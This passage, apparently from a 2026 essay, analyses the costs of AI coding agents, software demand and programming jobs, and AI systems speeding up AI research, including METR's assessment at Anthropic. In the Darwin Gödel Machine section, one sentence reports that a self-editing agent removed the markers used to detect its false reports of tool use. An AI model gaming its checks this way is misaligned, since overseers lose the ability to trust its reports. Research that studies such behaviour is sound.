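| Last year's job, last year | 2 million | $10 | $20 |
| Last year's job, now | 2 million | $1 | $2 |
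| A longer job, now | 20 million | $1 | $20 |

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the number of tokens models generate per task rose about 100,000-fold over the seven years METR has charted, or roughly fivefold a year.

Token use on a fixed task can fall. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. The cost fell about threefold rather than ninefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. The growth in token use therefore comes largely from giving models longer and harder jobs.

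### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

In December 2025 Ord asked whether agents were finishing longer tasks only because people were spending more on them. He divided the cost of a task at a model's 50 per cent time horizon by the hours a person would need for it. At their most economical, agents cost between 40 cents and $40 for each of those hours, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer on METR's figures.

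Agents cost much more per hour on tasks near the limit of their ability. Ord estimated that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and that OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. He concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend would measure what agents can do regardless of whether customers can afford it. Ord warned that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from the price of an older model, so their true costs might be several times lower.

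A reply on the discussion site LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, used METR's token counts for individual tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. When models succeeded at tasks near their 50 per cent horizon, the computation cost about 3 per cent as much as paying a person, and this share had not risen as horizons grew.

The two methods count the costs of different tasks. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks longer than the horizon, so Ord's method needs a budget large enough for those tasks. For GPT-5, it divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours, but GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of only $1.29. Capping spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost also hardly slowed progress, and horizons still doubled about every three months.

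The reply has better evidence about the trend, because it covers more models and examines what each task used. Its 3 per cent figure is less certain, because models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks and the costs are estimated from token counts and list prices. Including failed attempts raised the costs of some early reasoning models but made little difference for most others.

At $120 an hour, the 35 hours of writing in the stock program would cost $4,200. At 3 per cent of that, an agent would cost $126 per attempt, or about $250 per success if it succeeds half the time and a failure costs as much as a success. This is an extrapolation, because the 3 per cent comes from models with shorter horizons. It also leaves out the cost of review, which can easily be larger than the agent's.

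These figures compare agents with people but do not show how the cost of a completed task changes over time. Zhu tried to measure that but could not establish a decline, because all the intervals for price per task included zero. His test was weak because he had token counts from only one date, July or August 2026, and data on only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch's series of cheapest options.

Epoch AI raised a different objection to Ord, that a high price for a new ability may not last. Suppose reproducing a complex economic model's web interface costs $50,000 with the first agent able to do it. If the price fell tenfold each year, a customer who could wait would pay $5,000 after one year or $500 after two.

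Cheaper tokens do little for tasks that are far beyond an agent's horizon. *Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model, assumes that an agent's chance of success halves with every additional horizon of length. A task of length t then takes an average of 2^(t/h) attempts, where h is the horizon. If a person costs w an hour and an agent c, the agent is cheaper only when

t < h × log₂(w/c)

With c at 3 per cent of w, the limit is about five horizons. Cutting the price tenfold raises it to 8.4 horizons, while making the horizon ten times longer raises the limit in hours tenfold. The model probably overstates how quickly agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer. At five horizons, their chance of success is 1 in 32 in the model, compared with 1 in 6 on METR's curve when k is 1. The model also leaves out the cost of telling which attempt succeeded.

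### Companies' coding bills in 2026

Some bills were large even though prices fell. Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and used up its 2026 budget for AI tools within four months. According to Huxiu's *Uber工程师过度使用AI编程工具导致4个月耗尽全年预算* (2026), 95 per cent of the engineers used AI coding tools every month, AI generated 70 per cent of the code they submitted, and the tools cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month. Anthropic's average for Claude Code is $150 to $250. Huxiu's total of $24 million for the four months is a rough estimate, based on 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month each.

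*CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month. The businesses that use AI most heavily were spending about $7,500 per employee per month. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an Nvidia vice president as saying that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. His team does deep learning research, so its costs are a poor guide to those of an ordinary software department.

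Some of this spending was waste that managers had encouraged. Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, which rewarded employees for spending more. Both companies have since dropped their leaderboards. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked audio from the consultancy Accenture in which converting PDFs into presentation slides appears as a big source of token use.

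In June Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicted that AI coding costs would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. The forecast rests on several assumptions:

- Agents will use more and more tokens.
- Suppliers will charge by use instead of a fixed fee per person.
- Developers who now use AI lightly will come to rely on it.
- AI companies will raise prices to pay for their infrastructure and become profitable.

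Gartner's announcement gives no figure for either the salary or the spending. If a developer earns $10,000 a month, Uber's cap is 15 per cent of pay, and spending there would have to rise almost sevenfold to match the salary. The heaviest users, at $7,500, already spend three-quarters of that salary. The forecast is therefore plausible for some companies, but there is little evidence that it holds for an average developer.

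In March Gartner had also predicted that the cost to suppliers of running a trillion-parameter model would fall by more than 90 per cent between 2025 and 2030. The two forecasts are compatible if use grows faster than costs fall, or if suppliers keep the savings. A large bill also does not mean each task costs more than before, because the company may be getting much more work done. Uber's executives doubted this, and one said the productivity gains were not clear enough to justify the cost.

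### From request to usable result

An agent working at five times human speed would write the 35-hour stock program in seven hours. But a first version is often finished long before anyone can rely on it, as three of the earlier cases show.

| Job | Time to a first version | State of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Small: the school-trip application | 7 minutes | More than 24 hours of testing found several faults |
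| Medium: the exam-grading application | 3 working days | It graded a real exam, but needed repairs as it grew |
| Large: Carlini's C compiler | About 2 weeks, with 16 agents | It compiled Linux but could not fully replace GCC |

Several agents can shorten a job if it divides into separate pieces. Suppose a job needs 40 hours of agent work, and 8 of those hours consist of steps that each depend on the one before. With n agents, it takes at least

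8 + 32/n hours

The work takes 16 hours with four agents, 10 hours with 16 agents, and at least 8 hours with any number of agents. The agents also need time to combine their work, and they can get in each other's way, as Carlini's agents did.

Several agents can also attempt the whole job at the same time, so that one failure doesn't cause a delay. If four attempts each had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 94 per cent of the time. The real chance is lower, because attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason. The customer also pays for all four attempts, and somebody has to find one that works.

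Adding agents does not shorten the steps that happen outside the computer. Suppose the shop owner wants to let customers pay by instalments. She takes a day to settle the rules, the agents take 10 hours, the payment company takes five days to approve her account, and then she tries the system on a few customers for two weeks. The job takes just over 20 days, and instantaneous programming would shorten it by about 2 per cent. She could save more time by applying for the account first, then settling the rules and having the agents work while she waits. Old sales records might replace part of the trial, but they contain no customers who paid by instalments.

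Users now wait only minutes for a small job whose result they can judge at a glance, such as a chart or a renamed column.

### How low the price could go, and what could hold it up

The evidence does not point to any particular minimum price. In Epoch AI's earlier series, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By October 2024, a small Google model that scored much higher on the same general-knowledge test cost 7 cents per million. At that rate, a 20-million-token job costs $1.40. Chips and electricity keep the price above zero, but for work that a small model can do, it may be too low for most customers to notice.

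Further price falls depend mostly on better models and software. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If everything else stopped improving, the cost of computation would fall by about a third each year, and a tenfold fall would take nearly six years. Epoch AI suggests that models below some size are probably too small to be good general agents, so software improvements may slow.

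Current prices may also be artificially low. Landymore writes that AI companies in effect subsidise tokens to attract customers. If prices had to triple to cover the full cost, a task that now costs 3 per cent of a professional's pay would still cost only 9 per cent.

Scarce computing capacity could matter more. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply and that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If better software also halves the computation each task needs, a year's new chips can handle five times as many tasks as the previous year's. If customers want ten times as many tasks done, suppliers can keep prices high even while their costs fall.

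There may already be signs of this. Zhu found no fall in token prices, adjusted for ability, between January and July 2026, though the data fit anything from a 17 per cent fall to a 32 per cent rise. If a model does a task for 3 per cent of what a person would be paid, its price could rise about thirtyfold before the person became cheaper, so a shortage could make the best models much more expensive.

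Cheap models are less exposed to shortages because they need less computation for each task. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion for the number of agents the world's computers could soon support, assuming the agents run on cheap models. If a cheap model can write an owner's stock program, the owner could probably still get it written for a few dollars during a shortage of the best models.

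## What cheaper programming does to total spending and to specialist jobs

An owner who can get a stock program for a few dollars may also ask for one to plan her staff's shifts and another to compare suppliers' prices, neither of which was worth a programmer's fee. Her total bill can therefore go up even though each program costs less. If enough customers do the same, total spending on programming can also go up.

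### When a lower price raises spending

Economists describe this response with demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. Suppose the elasticity stays constant at e while the price falls to a fraction p of its old level. Customers then buy p^(−e) times as many programs, and their spending changes by a factor of

p × p^(−e) = p^(1 − e)

After a 90 per cent fall in price, p is 0.1.

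| Elasticity | Programs bought, compared with before | Total spending, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | the same |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 2 times |

Spending roughly doubles at an elasticity of 1.3 and falls to about a third at 0.5. Real elasticities rarely stay constant over such a large price drop. The first price cuts may attract many customers who had gone without, but an owner eventually has a program for everything she can think of, and further cuts then only reduce what she spends.

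The relevant price is the cost of the whole job. In the first section's example, making the writing 100 times faster cut the total only from 100 hours to about 65. At an elasticity of 1.3, a price fall of that proportion would raise spending by 14 per cent.

The number of jobs also depends on the share of spending that goes to wages. Suppose customers buy 20 times as many programs and total spending doubles, but wages fall from the whole cost of a program to 40 per cent of it. The total wage bill is then 2 × 0.4, or 80 per cent of what it was. If pay per person stays the same, a fifth of the jobs disappear.

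Customers also have a reason to wait if programs will be cheaper to write later. The American programmer Kent Beck compares this to deflation, when people put off buying because they expect lower prices. But he thinks the urge to try something immediately often wins once experiments cost almost nothing.

If a program costs £5,000 now and £500 next year, waiting saves £4,500, so the owner should wait unless a year's use is worth more than that. If the price is £50 now and £5 next year, waiting saves only £45, and almost any useful program is worth buying now. The prospect of lower prices should therefore delay expensive projects much more than small ones.

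### Three hundred times the gates, and a larger bill

Chip designers' output rose about 300-fold between 1990 and 2011 as their tools improved. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011), a joint planning document of the chip industry, reports that one designer could complete about 4,000 logic gates a year in 1990 and 1.2 million by 2011. A logic gate is a small circuit of about four transistors.

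Much of this growth came from reusing ready-made blocks in new chips, which multiplied output by about 18 on the roadmap's figures. All other improvements together multiplied it by about 16. A copied gate counts as much as a new one, so designers did not become 300 times faster at creating new circuits. The level of output is also uncertain, since a Japanese group's estimate for 1999 was at least six times as high as the roadmap's.

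The cost of designing a typical chip did not fall. ITRS's *Design* (2001) put it at about $15 million for a chip in a handheld organiser. ITRS's estimate for 2009 was $15.7 million, counting only hardware. By 2011 the estimate was $25.7 million for a portable device's chip with nearly 49 million gates, plus $14.1 million for the accompanying software. Companies used their designers' extra output to make much more complicated chips.

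The roadmap also estimated that without the new tools the same chips would have cost $342 million in 2001 and about $7.7 billion in 2011. These figures are about 23 and 300 times its estimates with the tools, which matches the growth in gates per designer since 1990. The calculation therefore assumes that companies would have ordered the same chip at any price (zero elasticity), although at $7.7 billion they would surely have made a simpler one.

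The most advanced chips now cost far more to design than earlier generations did. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated in 2018 that a 5-nanometre chip would cost about $540 million to design, compared with about $50 million for a 28-nanometre chip. Its later estimate for 2-nanometre chips, which went into mass production in late 2025, was about $725 million. These totals include software and testing. Many companies spend less, because the estimates are for large, mostly new designs.

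Demand looks highly elastic here, but cheaper design was not the only cause. Manufacturers were also learning to put more transistors on each chip, so companies would have wanted larger designs even if the design tools had not improved. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors called the cost of design the greatest threat to the industry's progress. It forecast that by 2025 software would turn an exact specification into a checked design, and that one designer would complete 95 million gates a year.

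### What official software prices measure

The American government publishes separate price indexes for packaged software, which companies sell to many customers, and custom software, which they write for one. FRED publishes both, with the packaged series in *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025). Both equal 100 in 2017.

| Year | Packaged software | Custom software |
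|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 756 | 110 |
| 2000 | 196 | 111 |
| 2010 | 126 | 106 |
| 2024 | 91 | 89 |

The price of packaged software fell 88 per cent in 39 years, while the price of custom software fell only 19 per cent. American consumer prices nearly tripled over the same period, so even custom software became much cheaper relative to other goods. Still, the table seems to show that writing a new program for one customer hardly became easier in the decades before the first coding assistants.

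Much of that impression comes from how statisticians build the price index for custom software. Each custom program is different, so they cannot track the price of the same one from year to year. Instead, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), they combine the price index for packaged software with an index of costs, chiefly the wages of programmers and systems analysts.

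Until 2003 the custom index used costs alone and assumed that programmers never became more productive, according to Strassner and Wasshausen (2021), in *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*. The bureau then gave costs a weight of 75 per cent and packaged prices 25 per cent. If costs rose by 3 per cent and packaged prices fell by 4, the custom index changed by

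(0.75 × 3) + (0.25 × −4) = 1.25 per cent

It would have risen by that amount even if every programmer had finished twice as many programs.

In 2018 the bureau added an adjustment for productivity and applied it to the years since 1997. From 2007 the adjustment averaged 0.8 percentage points a year. It relies partly on productivity across the whole private economy, so it would probably miss much of a sudden improvement in programming.

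Strassner and Wasshausen also describe an attempt to measure prices better, using a database of more than 8,000 software projects from 2006 to 2013. The database recorded each program's size in function points, a standard measure of how much a program does. Trial price indexes fell by about 10 to 25 per cent a year, while the published index rose by about 1 per cent a year. At the trial rates, prices would have fallen by between about half and almost nine-tenths in seven years. The bureau tested dozens of statistical models but found the results too volatile to use.

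Martin Fleming, a former chief economist of IBM, estimated in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology* (2023) that business software prices fell by 7.6 per cent a year from 2015 to 2020, 6.5 points a year faster than the official index. He assumed that companies' own developers became more productive at the same rate as those at software firms. But he treated revenue per developer as the best guide to productivity at those firms, and revenue also rises when a firm sells more copies of the same program.

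Using official prices, Fleming reports that American business spending on software, adjusted for price changes, grew by 10.5 per cent a year from 2002 to 2022, while prices fell by 1.6 per cent a year. Unadjusted spending therefore grew by about 8.7 per cent a year, and rose more than fivefold over the 20 years.

If cheaper software were the only reason spending rose, these figures would imply an elasticity of about 6. If prices had actually fallen by 7.6 per cent a year throughout, the same spending would imply an elasticity of about 2. Neither is a reasonable estimate, because businesses also bought more software when they moved onto the internet and their customers got smartphones. The figures are consistent with an elasticity above 1 but do not establish it.

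Official statistics will also miss some of the software that agents write. To value software that companies write for themselves, the Bureau of Economic Analysis starts with half the wages of their programmers and analysts, because it assumes they spend about half their time on new software. If the shop owner gets an agent to write her shift planner, the bureau has no programmer's wages to count.

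### From about 1,200 programmers to 1.7 million developers

Simon's forecast that the programming occupation would become extinct has so far been wrong about the total number of programmers. Historians often estimate that the United States had about 1,200 programmers in the mid-1950s. FORTRAN then cut one company's programming cost per instruction to about a quarter of what it had been, yet the number of programmers still grew enormously.

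| Year | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1950s | about 1,200 | not counted separately |
| 1967 | at least 100,000 | not counted separately |
| 1980 | more than 300,000 | not counted separately |
| 2000 | about 700,000 | about 700,000 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1.71 million |
| 2024 or 2025 | 121,200 | 1.72 million |

The figure for 1980 comes from Fortune (2025), and those for 2000 and 2019 come from Gorelik. In these later statistics, a programmer mostly writes code to someone else's design, while a developer also works out what the program should do. The number of programmers has fallen since the dot-com boom, a decline that began long before coding agents existed, while the number of developers has more than doubled.

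The last row exaggerates the recent fall in programmers because it comes from a different kind of count. The earlier figures rely on what households tell the government about their jobs, while the newest rely mainly on employers, and an employee may call herself a programmer when her employer calls her a developer. Fortune put the number of programmers in early 2025 at about half the peak of more than 700,000, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* gives 121,200 for 2024.

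The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, updated in August 2026, reports 1,717,800 developers and 187,600 testers in 2025. The bureau expects the number of developers to grow by 10 per cent by 2035, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations. Two editions earlier, it had forecast 17 per cent growth over a decade.

Employment at companies that design computer systems fell 5 per cent from its peak of 2.48 million in March 2023 to 2.36 million in September 2026, though it remained above its level before the pandemic. Pallás (2026) uses these government figures in *Good Night, and Good Luck*. They include staff who are not programmers.

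### Hiring at the top and the bottom

Job postings respond faster than employment, because companies can stop hiring without laying anyone off. American software postings reached 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level in February 2022 and then fell by around 70 per cent. Pallás calculates that more than half of the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Rising interest rates had made projects that would pay off only years later less attractive, and many companies had overhired during the pandemic.

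Software postings have since recovered somewhat. In America they rose by almost 15 per cent between the launch of Claude Code in February 2025 and the middle of 2026, while all postings fell by 7 per cent, according to Hiring Lab, the research group of the job-search site Indeed. Software postings were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level. In Britain, developer postings rose by 14 per cent from January 2025 to the summer of 2026, while total vacancies fell by about 10 per cent (Fortune, 2026).

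Employers mostly want experienced people. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the American increase between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title, some of them also senior, accounted for 37 per cent.

Beginners have done much worse:

- Employment among American developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent from 2024, while the number of older developers grew, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Pallás cites.
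- Postings for beginners fell by 27 per cent in four years, and senior developers' pay jumped, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*.
- About 7.1 per cent of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering were unemployed, according to Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*.

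AI is a plausible cause, because agents are best at the kind of small, well-defined tasks that companies used to give beginners. But the graduates' unemployment also reflects the many students who enrolled during the hiring boom, and companies that cut back usually stop hiring before they lay off experienced staff. The difference between young and older developers is better evidence of AI's effect than either group's figures alone, since high interest rates affect both.

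### Signs that people are making more software

If demand is elastic, the number of programs should be rising quickly. GitHub reported 121 million new repositories (folders that hold a project's code) for 2025. Developers recorded nearly a billion sets of changes there, about a quarter more than in 2024. The analytics company Appfigures found that new submissions to Apple's App Store also rose by about a quarter in 2025.

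These totals include abandoned experiments, near-copies and programs that nobody uses. The releases that Demirer and colleagues tracked are closer to finished software, and AI tools increased their number by 30 per cent. That is a real increase, though far smaller than the twentyfold one in the worked example. However, the full cost of a program has not fallen by 90 per cent either, so the data do not yet show whether elasticity is high or low. The number of new software firms would be an even weaker guide, because a shop owner who builds a program for her own use does not found a software company.

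Job postings are also imperfect evidence of demand for developers. A company may hire several people through one posting, or leave one up with no intention of hiring. Pallás cites an estimate that companies had no intention of hiring for 18 to 22 per cent of the postings on one recruiting platform.

### Whether the profession will grow again

Gorelik argues from this history that programmers should expect another expansion. People have predicted their disappearance roughly once a decade since 1959. In 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv called programming a profession with no future, and quoted a specialist who blamed application generators and "artificial-intelligence languages". In Gorelik's account, each new tool took over a chore, and programmers moved up to deciding what the program should do. He expects AI to do the same, because deciding is "the part nobody has automated".

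When a tool makes one part of a job cheaper, customers order more of the whole, and the remaining parts need more people. The argument holds as long as this effect lasts. Demand for senior developers now seems to be rising this way, since somebody has to direct the agents and review their code.

The counterargument is that more demand for programs creates more jobs only if part of the work still requires people. With earlier tools, it always did. A compiler could not choose a refund policy or investigate a complaint, so every additional program meant more work for people. If machines also take over stating what a program should do, checking it and fitting it to its setting, customers can order 20 times as many programs without employing anyone to make them.

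Horses had a similar history. Railways increased the work for horses for decades, because more goods needed carting to and from stations. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at about 26 million around 1918, then fell to about 3 million by 1960, as cars, lorries and tractors took over the rest of their work. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in the 1980s. The comparison is limited, because people can retrain and vote, but it shows that demand for labour can grow alongside new machines for decades and still collapse when a machine can do the whole job.

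The two arguments lead to different forecasts for the next few years.

| | If agents work like earlier tools | If agents take over the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | Rises | Rises faster |
| Developers employed | Grows, perhaps by the official 10 per cent over a decade | Falls even while spending on software rises |
| Beginners | Hiring recovers as companies find new work for them | Hiring keeps falling |
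| Senior developers | Stay scarce and well paid | Do well until agents can review and plan, then lose work too |
| Where the money goes | Largely to wages | Largely to computing and the owners of the models |

So far, events fit the left-hand column for senior developers and the right-hand column for beginners. We would expect to see the same pattern early in a complete takeover if agents learn the easier jobs first. The recovery in senior hiring is therefore good evidence that agents still need experienced people in 2026, but weak evidence about whether they will in 2030.

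Gorelik's claim about deciding is too strong, since coding agents already make many of a developer's design decisions. He also doesn't separate those decisions from the customer's decisions about what the program should do. The shop owner may always have to say whether a customer can return a cake with a name on it, but she is not a programmer, and she can tell an agent as easily as she could tell a developer. People could therefore keep deciding what programs should do, and even spend more hours on it than before, while far fewer of them make a living from programming.

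## Systems that improve their own ability to program

How soon agents could take over a developer's whole job depends partly on the pace of AI research, and agents now do some of that research. If better agents help people build even better ones, costs that have hardly moved so far could fall sooner than past trends suggest. But people use the term "self-programming" for several activities, some of which don't make the system better at programming.

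### Three kinds of self-programming

In the simplest case, a system writes a program for a new task. METR's *Notes* list an example from March 2026, in which Nikola Jurkovic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to rebuild two card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, so people could play them in a text window. Jurkovic chose the task, the games' designers had already worked out the rules, and the model was no better at programming afterwards.

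A system can also edit the scaffold, the software around its own model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent and repeated the same steps 80 times:

1. The system picks an agent from its collection, and a model reads the records of tasks that agent failed.
2. The model suggests an improvement, and the agent changes its own code accordingly.
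3. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still works, it joins the collection, and later versions can build on it.

The best agent's success rate on problems from SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent, although the underlying model never changed. Useful edits included adding a tool for viewing part of a file and a routine that made several attempts and picked the best. The researchers wrote the first agent and the program that ran the steps. They also chose the tests and kept everything in an isolated environment. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. When the researchers used the system to try to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, one version removed the markers used to detect such reports.

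Finally, a system can help to train its successor. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and keeps those that score well. The system made one calculation in the training of Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent. The calculation therefore took up only about 5 per cent of the run. Engineers had chosen the calculation and written the test that scored each attempt.

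### When improvement feeds on itself

A simple model shows when this kind of help leads to faster and faster progress. Suppose that AI of ability A makes research Aᵃ times as fast, but each further gain takes Aᵇ times as much work, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Then

growth in ability per year = k × Aᵃ / Aᵇ = k × A^(a − b)

where k is the growth rate at the start. In the table, ability starts at 1 and at first grows by one unit a year.

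| a − b | Growth rate once ability has doubled | Ability after four years |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Half the original rate | 3 |
| 0 | The original rate | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times the original rate | 9 |
| 1 | Twice the original rate | 55 |

Growth speeds up if a is larger than b, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if b is larger. AI can therefore greatly speed up research without causing runaway growth, as long as new ideas become harder to find at least as quickly as AI improves the search for them. If a − b is more than 1, the equation predicts infinite ability within a finite time, so some limit it leaves out must slow growth before then.

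One such limit is computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

With ten times the labour and the same computing power, progress is about 3.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, a company would need ten times as much of both. If computing power stays fixed, the exponent a in the feedback model shrinks to 0.55a. With a at 1 and b at 0.7, for example, a − b changes from 0.3 to −0.15, so growth slows down instead of speeding up.

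Some ideas also work only in very large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a huge one 4 times as efficient. Some apparent progress in methods then depends on ever larger training runs, and would stop if computing power stopped growing. Davidson thinks this weakens the case for runaway progress only slightly, because AI companies probably remeasure their methods every few months.

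### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a system that improved its own ability to program would pull far ahead of everyone else. Their blog posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which would use its tools to improve them, keep the improvements secret and eventually undercut most industries. He thought the American inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough,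 because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky attributed the difference to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools saved his team time but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would improve the system doing the research. In the feedback model, Yudkowsky thought the parameter a had been small for Engelbart and would be large for AI.

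Both men have turned out to be partly right. The same general models now write shop software and help with AI research, which looks more like Yudkowsky's single capable system than a set of specialised tools. But they learned from text and code by millions of people, so the small insights did come from a large community, as Hanson expected. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI also score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, so no single system has left the others behind. Hanson listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together, and leaks still worry AI companies.

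### What METR found at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR, which took no payment, look for this feedback inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees.

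METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
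| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, and found no bottleneck to progress. People still did or directed the most important parts of training, where METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions". Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might soon change.

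No outside reader can check the 80 per cent figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to estimate a and b.

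The benchmark trend has another possible explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in a LessWrong thread (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, after the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same one-off gain a year later, and coding agents may have had little to do with it. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI now accounts for most of the faster pace. METR's reasons are among the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

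Tadepalli's objection is different. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments too. Suppose AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its research computing to match. Progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only 2^0.55, an increase of 46 per cent. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If he is right, AI can keep speeding up research only as long as the company can keep getting more chips.

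### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger change in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve through better methods and through larger training runs. If the runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
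2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold gain, which is close to Cotra's figure. But such estimates are weak support, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Cotra also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so the calculation cannot confirm that it did.

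A count of finished code relies less on memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa, another METR researcher, argued in *Because 8 ≈ e²* (2026) that the gain in useful work was plausibly more than twofold. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each result needs a fixed amount of code and of other work. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their results, which would require only twice as much code. The eightfold increase suggests that they have found uses for the additional code, such as testing more ideas, although those extra ideas may be worse. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

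### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, a model meets it if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in its public risk report in August but put it below a doubling, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

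In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from METR's published findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra's conclusion depends on METR's estimate, so it does not independently confirm that estimate.

### OpenAI's record of prediction

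On 22 November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. For each token, it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 0.22 if p is 0.8. OpenAI averaged the loss over some of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

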